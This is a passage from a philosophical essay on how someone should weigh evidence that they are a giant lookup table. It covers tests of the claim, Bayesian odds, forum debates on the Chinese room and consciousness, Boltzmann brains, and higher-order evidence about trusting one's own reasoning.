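The hospital team's scans, duplicate and printout are not independent of one another, because they all depend on the same people and the same interpretation of the device. Independent evidence might come from a surgeon who finds the device without having heard of the team, or a historian who finds the accounts of whoever paid for the table. Scans from ten more hospitals would be less useful, because one hidden dummy would fool all ten.

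The team also has to explain why the case against tables seemed so good. It can easily explain why you say that you work things out, but the same explanation would fit anyone, so it gives no reason to think that you in particular are a table. The serious reasons for disbelief were the size of the table and the question of who filled it. The team needs to show what physicists got wrong about storage and how anyone could have worked out replies for lives you never lived. If it says only that storing and filling the table must have been possible because the table exists, it assumes what it set out to prove.

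A GLUT in your head would need far more entries than your brain has atoms, so the team's claim does imply that its storage material can hold more than ordinary physics allows. You could test this without involving your head. You could ask the team for a grain of the material with a billion atoms, which would be smaller than a bacterium. You would then generate a trillion random binary digits yourself, have the team store them in the grain, and seal it in a box that blocks any signal from outside. If you can read all the digits back, the grain holds about a thousand for every atom, far more than ordinary matter should be able to hold. Compression couldn't explain the result, because the digits are random.

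A second test uses the device in your skull. Before each of forty questions, an outsider tosses a coin and, on heads, erases the one entry you are about to use. If you are a GLUT, you should fail to reply on exactly those turns. You should also answer when someone repeats the question, because the longer history leads to another entry. The chance of matching forty coin tosses by luck is about one in a trillion. But a device that jammed your speech on command would give the same result, so this test is much easier to fake than the one with the grain.

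Suppose laboratories around the world repeated the storage test successfully. The size argument would then be wrong, and your probability for the claim would rise from 10^-12 to the 10^-8 that you assumed for that case. If the chance of a deceiver who can pass every check were still one in a million, the odds that you are a table could reach at most 1 to 200, so you should still say no. Two more kinds of check, each of which only 1 in 100 of the remaining deceivers could pass, would raise that limit to 50 to 1. If an honest mistake were by then even less likely than such a deceiver, the odds would be close to the limit, and you should believe the team.

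## If the evidence stands: what to revise, and whether to trust one's own reasoning

Suppose the hospital team passes every test and you come to believe, at odds of 50 to 1, that you are a lookup table. You will then have to revise some of your other beliefs, possibly including your belief that you can judge a proof.

### How far the doubt should spread

Two people on the web forum LessWrong argued about this in the comments on a post about weaknesses of the Turing test. They were discussing John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. One commenter took the room to be a lookup table, though another reader pointed out that Searle describes a set of rules. The commenter wrote that if he met such a table, he would sooner believe that he was being "spoofed" than trust his senses. If something convinced him anyway,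 he would have to rethink how complicated conversation is and even his grounds for believing that humans understand things, and he would probably conclude that the table had understood nothing he said.

A critic didn't see why, since the lack of a big enough storage device is only a practical objection to such a table. The commenter agreed that such a table is possible in principle. But he had thought one extremely improbable because of the practical objection, and being so wrong would make him doubt his judgement of anything that seemed intelligent.

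The critic then described two worlds. In both, you enjoy a witty conversation until someone tells you that your partner is a lookup table, and you stop believing there was any intelligence behind the wit. In world A, the informant is right. In world B, the informant is a hoaxer and your partner is a human accomplice, so you are wrong. The critic asked what the difference is between the worlds if you can't tell which one you are in without opening the room.

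The commenter replied that he was already assuming something had convinced him. Knowing that people can fool him should make him harder to convince, but if something convinces him anyway, he should act on it. Someone who says he would keep his old beliefs after a convincing event is denying that such an event could happen, which the commenter called "fighting the hypothetical".

The two worlds differ even if you can't tell which one you are in, because in world B you are dismissing a person as a machine. Someone in world B who checked carefully is mistaken but not unreasonable. At odds of 50 to 1, about one in every 51 people with evidence as good as yours has fallen for a hoax or a mistake, and all 51 should still believe their evidence. But the critic is right that being convinced doesn't rule out world B. The commenter's word "convinced" makes it easy to treat odds of 50 to 1 as certainty,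 and the remaining 1 in 51 chance can matter a great deal when you decide what to do.

They also disagreed about which beliefs to revise. The commenter said he would lose much of his confidence that he can learn about a system by talking to it, but hardly any of his confidence that he was wearing socks. He thought a belief should change more the more closely it is related to talking tables. The critic thought such a table would be close to a miracle and would make him question everything, even his belief about the socks, because socks are physical objects and a working table would make him doubt his idea of what a physical object is.

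The commenter is right about the socks. An event with a probability of 10^-12 is about as surprising as forty heads in a row, and forty heads would make you doubt the coin long before your socks. What matters is how you explain the surprise. Suppose you were 99.99 per cent sure of your socks. After accepting the table, you think it 99 per cent likely that physicists were wrong about storage, and 1 per cent likely that your senses are so faulty that they tell you no more about your feet than a coin toss would. Your confidence in the socks becomes:

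0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

Your doubt is about fifty times larger than before but still small. You can't make faulty senses a much more probable explanation without weakening the case that you are a lookup table, because you examined the evidence with the same senses.

The commenter probably exaggerates the damage to conversation, though. A good table talks just as a person would, so the chance that a new acquaintance is a table depends on how common tables are. Suppose one of the thousand people you have talked to turns out to be a table. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record, gives the next person a 2 in 1,002 chance of being one. That is about two billion times 10^-12, but you should still be 99.8 per cent sure that they are not a table.

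### Would a convincing table be conscious?

A similar exchange took place under *Eight questions for computationalists*, a post addressed to people who believe that consciousness is just computation, a claim it treats as hogwash. One commenter objected that if only a system's outputs matter, a dumb but fast lookup table could be conscious. Another asked why that would be a problem. A convincing table would go against his intuitions about what consciousness requires and about what a convincing imitation requires. If he had to give up his intuition about imitation, he saw no reason to keep the one about consciousness. He didn't expect ever to meet such a table, but if he did, he would no longer be very confident that it wasn't conscious.

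The objector replied that these are separate intuitions. You can record a program's behavior and play it back, but a program that prints stored digits of pi isn't calculating pi. Someone else pointed out that a recording is only a transcript, whereas a table has to answer every possible input, and thought a table that covered a whole human life would contain consciousness.

Whether the failure of one intuition should make you doubt the other depends on why you held them. If you doubted that a table could talk because you thought you had a good sense of what simple mechanisms can do, that sense has failed badly, and you should trust it less about consciousness too. But if you doubted it because the table wouldn't fit in the universe, you were wrong about storage, which has almost no bearing on which things have experiences, so the objector's point about pi is as strong as before.

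The two of them were discussing a lookup table they might meet. If you accept that you are a lookup table yourself, you have to accept that at least one lookup table has experiences, because you are having them.

### Who worked out your verdict?

You believe the hospital team because you examined its evidence and found it convincing. But if the team is right, your verdict was a stored entry, and whether you should trust it depends on how the entry got into the table. The possible origins described in *GAZP vs. GLUT* helped set the prior, and they also affect how much you should trust your own verdicts.

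Suppose the builders ran a competent reasoner through every possible history and recorded its replies. In some of those histories, the reasoner saw a sound proof, and in others it saw a flawed one. If it accepted every sound proof and missed the error in a flawed one 1 time in 100, the table does the same:

P(accept | sound proof) / P(accept | flawed proof) = 1 / 0.01 = 100

The likelihood ratio is the same as if you had worked through the proof yourself. A multiplication table does no multiplying, but that doesn't make its products less reliable. So you can believe that you are a table filled by a competent reasoner and still trust the judgement that led you to believe it.

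When the reasoner saw the team's scans, the builders were showing it invented images of a device in its head. It had no such device, so its conclusion was false. The conclusion became true only when the table repeated it about you. The reasoner hadn't reasoned badly, but it couldn't detect perfectly faked scans, and neither can a table that copies it, so you still need the tests for deceit.

Now suppose that the builders filled the table at random, so that an entry is no more likely to accept a sound proof than a flawed one. To keep the sum simple, let it accept each with probability 0.5:

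P(accept | sound proof) / P(accept | flawed proof) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

If the proof convinces you that you are a random lookup table, you can no longer treat your acceptance of it as evidence that it is correct. You lose your reason for believing the conclusion, so you give it up. But then you no longer have any special reason to distrust your judgement, and the proof still seems good to you, so you accept it again and the cycle repeats.

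You can escape the cycle by treating the two origins as separate claims. Good evidence can persuade you that you are a table filled by a competent reasoner, because believing that doesn't discredit the evidence, but it can't give you a lasting reason to believe that you are a random table, because that belief would discredit it. If the team says that your table came about by chance, you can accept that there is a table without accepting the team's account of its origin.

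A lookup table could also be reliable on every subject except whether it is a lookup table. The builders might have copied a competent reasoner's entries and then changed some of them so that you accept any argument that you are a lookup table. Nothing in ordinary life would reveal this, but an outsider could test for it by giving you a hundred such arguments, half of them with planted errors, and checking your verdicts. If the builders had made this change, you would accept all hundred and be right about only 50.

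### Boltzmann brains

Physicists have met a similar problem with Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain is matter that briefly comes together by chance in the exact arrangement of a human brain, with false memories. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the problem arises if the universe lasts extraordinarily long and random fluctuations can produce conscious observers. Boltzmann brains would then vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so it seems you should believe you are probably one of them.

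You might try to show that you aren't. In an imaginary dialogue in Sean Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), a scientist observes the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second and looks again. If the radiation were a chance fluctuation, it should have disappeared, but it is still there. A colleague replies that in such a universe, nearly everyone who remembers making this check also came about by chance, along with the memory.

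Carroll agrees that we can't get evidence against being chance observers of this kind, but he still rejects theories that imply we probably are. If your brain came together by chance, so did your beliefs about physics, including the physics that predicted Boltzmann brains. You can't believe the theory and also think you have good reason to believe it. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, a term he takes from David Albert, and recommends giving them a prior of zero or nearly zero. He thinks cosmologists should change or replace such a theory, because they have no way to tell whether they are among its few ordinary observers.

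Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. It is clearly enough for a random table, which would have almost no chance of producing sensible conversation for years, so nearly any other explanation of your life is better. Even if the table only said that it remembered those years, it would be very unlikely to produce one coherent paragraph. The calculation is less straightforward for Boltzmann brains, because the theory predicts enormous numbers of them with exactly your thoughts.

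Carroll accepts that an unstable theory could be true. If you were a random table, the team could have excellent evidence of it, since its members have ordinary brains and no reason to distrust themselves. But if you came to the same belief by your own reasoning, the belief would undermine that reasoning. Carroll's argument doesn't apply to a table filled by a competent reasoner, so you can't use it to dismiss everything the team says.

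### When you learn that your judgement may be impaired

People often learn that their reasoning may be unreliable without having to conclude that it is worthless. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of your own reasoning higher-order evidence. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a doctor who has just prescribed a treatment when a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness, but the doctor should be less confident about the prescription until he has rechecked it.

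In another of Christensen's examples, you are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. You correctly conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then you learn that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get almost all such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. He thinks you should become much less confident, even if you happen to be immune. Going only by the drug's record, your chance of being right is about 20 per cent. You can't argue that you must be immune because your answer is obviously right, since affected people say the same thing. Becoming less confident means setting aside, or "bracketing", your reasons for the answer, although they are as good as they ever were. A friend who didn't drink the coffee can remain certain of the same answer.

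Christensen's view implies that, in the hospital, you can't defend your judgement by saying that the proof is obviously sound, so a competent reasoner must have filled your table. You need evidence that doesn't depend on your own reading of the proof, such as your score on the hundred arguments or other people's judgement of the proof. The team's claim is only about your head, so everyone else is in the position of the friend who didn't drink the coffee.

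But higher-order evidence has to be credible before it counts for much. At the start, you were very unlikely to be a lookup table, so the team's remark that you never followed the argument gave you almost no reason to distrust your reasoning. The remark becomes a serious worry only once it is fairly probable that you are a table.

You also have to be consistent about what you distrust. If you set aside only your verdict on the proof, you return to the prior of 10^-12. But you reached that prior by reasoning about how large a table would be and who could have filled it. If being a table would discredit all your reasoning, it would discredit that reasoning too, and you would have no reason to prefer 10^-12 to any other number. General distrust of your own mind is therefore no reason to reject the team's claim.

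### The case for keeping your conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and is justifiably 99 per cent sure. Then she notices that she is flying so high that the thin air may be affecting her judgement without her feeling it. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude are right only half the time. The instrument readings still support her conclusion, but relying on it seems reckless. Some philosophers nevertheless deny that doubts about your reasoning should change what you conclude from good evidence.

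Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that in cases like this the correct rules conflict, since you ought to believe the conclusion and also ought to suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the solutions she considers:

- We could add an exception for people who may be impaired. But Aisha could also get evidence that she is misapplying the rule with its exception, so we would need another exception.
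- We could rank the rules. But the rule that does the ranking would be open to the same kind of doubt.
- We could have a single rule that gives the right response to every possible situation. It would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. And if no evidence could ever count against following that rule, we might as well say the same about the simple rule that Aisha began with.

Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the idea that higher-order evidence can defeat an ordinary belief. On her view, Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel, even while she doubts that she reasoned well.

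Sophie Horowitz has pointed out an awkward consequence of this view. Suppose Aisha makes ten such flights and believes her own calculation each time. She can then count all ten answers as correct. If the thin air had reduced her to guessing, the chance of ten correct answers would be 1 in 1,024, so she would conclude that the air doesn't affect her. But she has checked the answers only against her own opinion. So an outsider should mark your verdicts on the hundred arguments.

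Other critics look for a fault in Lasonen-Aarnio's argument itself. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, says it relies on an assumption she can't justify. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, also defends the view she attacks.

That view has its own difficulty, which resembles the cycle with the random table. Suppose you follow the principle that you should listen to doubts about your reasoning, and then someone gives you good reason to doubt the principle. If you follow it, you should stop believing it. But once you stop, you no longer have the same reason to take the doubt seriously. The philosopher Adam Elga would exempt such principles from doubt. Christensen thinks you should keep following the principle even while you doubt it.

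On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, if the proof is sound, you should believe that you are a lookup table even while you suspect that you judged the proof badly. On Christensen's, you should suspend judgement until you have independent support. The disagreement matters mainly while you are alone with the proof, because both views let you believe it once reliable outsiders confirm it. Until then, Christensen gives the better practical advice. In his example, someone has drugged you and you are working out a dose for a critically ill patient. It would plainly be unacceptable to rely on your own reasoning without asking anyone else to confirm it, even if your calculation happened to be correct.

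### What you would do differently

If you accepted that you were a table filled by a competent reasoner, most of your life could go on as before. You would still have reason to go home and turn off the oven. Asking for advice would still be worthwhile, because a GLUT's replies depend on what it has heard. Thinking quietly before you answer would also help. The builders ran the reasoner through those quiet minutes too, and it would have used them to think, so the entry at the end of them holds its considered answer. Getting enough sleep would still matter, since the table would copy a tired reasoner's mistakes.

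The duplicate device would become a serious worry, because anyone who had it could look up what you would say in any situation, including those where you give away your bank PIN. They could test threats and sales pitches on it until they found one that would work on you. You would want the team to destroy the duplicate or lock it up. You would also want to know when your entries run out, because a finite table can only cover a life of limited length.

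You should be careful with any decision that you can't undo. At odds of 50 to 1, there is still 1 chance in 51 that you have an ordinary brain. If the team offers to replace a worn part of the device, in an operation that would kill anyone with an ordinary brain, accepting would carry about a 2 per cent risk of death for that reason alone.

Other people should be careful too. Suppose a surgeon accepts the same odds and thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a table can feel pain. The chance that you would feel the operation is then:

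1/51 + 50/51 × 1/5 ≈ 0.22

The surgeon should give you an anaesthetic.
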